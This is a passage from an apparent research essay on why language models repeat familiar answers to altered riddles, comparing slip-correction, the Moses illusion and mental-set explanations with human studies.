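A slip that produces this exact text is much less likely than a slip of any kind. If one in 50 writers who mean the famous riddle gets the cowboy's last day wrong, and all six wrong days are equally likely, then "Monday" appears by mistake once in 300 times. If users mean the famous riddle 99 times as often as the changed one, the chance that a writer who typed "Monday" meant the famous one is about 25%, so the literal reading is the better guess. If they mean it 999 times as often, the chance is about 77%, and the old answer is the better guess. Nobody seems to have measured how often users ask either version, so either reading of the cowboy riddle could be the more likely one.

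Some of the other cases are clearer. The description of ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" probably looks like careless writing.

The model's answer to the rabbit puzzle is harder to defend as a guess that the writer made a slip. If the ordinary puzzle is 99 times as common as the changed one, writers would have to make that slip about one time in ten for the ordinary answer to be ten times as likely to be right. Writers surely don't type "permanently infertile" by accident that often. The same is true of the sentence ruling out the Tower of Hanoi and the statement that the parents agree to a blood transfusion.

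A slip also cannot explain why a model would ignore an operator's notice that the refund period has changed, because an operator might mistype the new number but would be very unlikely to announce a change by accident. The model might still doubt that the notice is true, as Gemini doubted the date. The same arithmetic applies to that doubt if s is the chance of seeing such a notice when it is false or fictional.

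There is some evidence that people make this kind of inference without meaning to. The sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) estimated how likely various sentences were to be the intended one, and how easily each could have turned into the one on the page. These estimates helped predict the strength of the illusion. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT also read implausible sentences non-literally, and did so more often when the wording was more likely to be a slip.

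If models are correcting slips, typing errors elsewhere in a message should make them give the old answer more often, because a careless writer is more likely to have got the riddle wrong. The other three explanations give no reason to expect this, since the riddle would be unchanged. Telling a model that the text contains no errors should make old answers less common, but in Jang and colleagues' test it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Correcting slips therefore probably explains some of the models' wrong answers, but not most of them.

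### The Moses illusion

When an experimenter asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", though most of them know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the first experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. People answered 52.3% of the misleading questions as if they were sound, though they knew the relevant facts and had been told that some questions might be faulty. The error disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

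The usual explanation is incomplete matching, in which a reader compares the question with memory only roughly and accepts it if enough fits. *The Moses illusion* describes this as a two-step process, in which a reader looks closely only if the rough check suggests a mismatch. Moses passes the rough check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God gave commands about water.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review experiments by Reder and Kusbit that ruled out several simpler explanations:

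- People didn't skip the wrong name. If anything, they spent longer reading it when they failed to notice the error.
- They didn't lack the fact. Studying the correct facts beforehand made their answers faster and more accurate, but didn't help them notice wrong names.
- They weren't just being polite. They found it easier to ignore the errors than to report them, whereas politeness would require noticing an error first and then ignoring it.

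The last result is evidence against a deliberate decision to overlook the error. It doesn't rule out an automatic correction, which would also make the intended question easier to answer than the literal one. Incomplete matching and the inference about slips are therefore harder to tell apart than the experiments suggest.

The table shows how several changes affected the percentage of misleading questions that people answered as if the questions were correct. The first row compares two separate experiments by Erickson and Mattson. The next two rows are from Kamas and colleagues, and the last is from Speckmann and Unkelbach.

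| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the wrong name first, in a true-or-false statement | 52% | 27% |
| Printing the wrong name in capitals | 34% | 25% |
| First asking about something that sets Moses apart from Noah | 42% | 30% |
| Paying up to €12 for correct answers | 45% | 39% |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Capitals helped people notice wrong names, but also made them more likely to reject valid questions. Payment made people skip more questions but didn't increase the number of correct answers. Only the earlier question, such as which sea Moses parted, helped people tell flawed questions from valid ones without making them more suspicious in general.

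The payment result also distinguishes this error from some of the water jar results. A person who keeps using a working formula may be saving effort, but people still fell for the Moses question when they could earn money by reading carefully. Speckmann and Unkelbach also let participants mark the question as unanswerable, yet with no money at stake, participants still picked the misleading answer about half the time.

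This seems a closer human parallel to the altered riddles than the Einstellung effect does. The solver knows the original fact, but one word has changed, and the wrong answer comes easily, with no sign of a mistake. In one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, people gave the misleading answer to 52% of the questions whose facts they knew. This figure approximates a persistence rate for people, which the riddle experiment couldn't provide because it excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle.

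The parallel with the Moses question is weaker for the other cases. The correct response to that question is to object, whereas an altered riddle has a new answer. People notice the error when the name replacing Moses is as odd as Nixon, while GPT-4o still considered a bleed in a man without a brain. GPT-5 often mentioned the decisive finding in the medical cases it got wrong, so it had done more than a rough check. The Einstellung effect remains the better comparison for a method learned over thirty exchanges.

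Older models fell for questions like the one about Moses. One question in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The natural reply is Antoni Gaudí, which misses that the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the natural but wrong reply to 72% of such questions. According to *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024), GPT-4 mostly avoided these errors. Models were still failing on altered riddles in 2026, so the two errors may have different causes. However, later models may also have read about the Moses illusion itself.

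A heavier workload can bring a similar error back. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models do arithmetic while answering questions about sentences. The models misread some implausible sentences as plausible, though they had understood the same sentences without the arithmetic. The errors suggest the models relied on the main words and general knowledge and neglected the small words that changed the meaning.

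Incomplete matching predicts that an earlier question will help if it brings up a difference between the new word and the old one. Before giving the altered cowboy riddle, a researcher could ask whether Monday comes at the start or the end of the working week, which distinguishes it from the day in the original riddle. Another option is to ask how many hours Monday has, which doesn't distinguish the two days. Both questions mention Monday, and neither changes the likelihood of a slip. If only the first question made the old answer less common, the other three explanations could not easily account for the result.

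### Whether human names for model errors help

Terms such as "Einstellung" and "blindness" come from the study of people. Using them for models suggests that people and models share a mechanism, which nobody has shown. McCoy and colleagues argue against evaluating models as if they were human, because tests designed for people are likely to reveal what models have in common with people and miss the weaknesses that only models have.

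Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve tasks that psychologists use to show errors in human reasoning. The models often got them wrong, but mostly not in the way people do. Claude 2 had the highest proportion of typical human errors, and these made up only about 37% of its wrong answers. In the riddle experiment, people had trouble with one version and models with the other.

A human label can also be misleading when applied to a model. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 standard personality tests after asking it to pretend that it was not an AI. In a person, its answers would suggest poor mental health, including low self-esteem and a loss of contact with reality. But the answers varied considerably between sessions, so the tests probably didn't measure a lasting personality.

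The best reply is that a label can describe what a system does without explaining it. Kim and colleagues write only of a "functional resemblance" between the biases of models and people. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly defines a "semantic illusion" as a wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same or an equivalent question with no further training. A model that fails on a trivial puzzle in its famous wording but solves Malek and colleagues' reworded version would probably qualify. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the model has anything like human attention or memory.

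A label like "mental set" is helpful if it leads to tests that could show it does not fit. The idea led Chen and colleagues to compare original and altered medical cases, which showed how often models kept the old diagnosis. It also led de Langis and colleagues to test models on card sorting, where the label did not fit because most of the errors did not follow the old rule.

The label "mental set" currently has the least support in cases where an operator corrects a fact the model has learned. The operator has already pointed out the change, so the model doesn't have to discover it. If the learned fact outweighs the correction inside the model, a warning to look more carefully would do little good.
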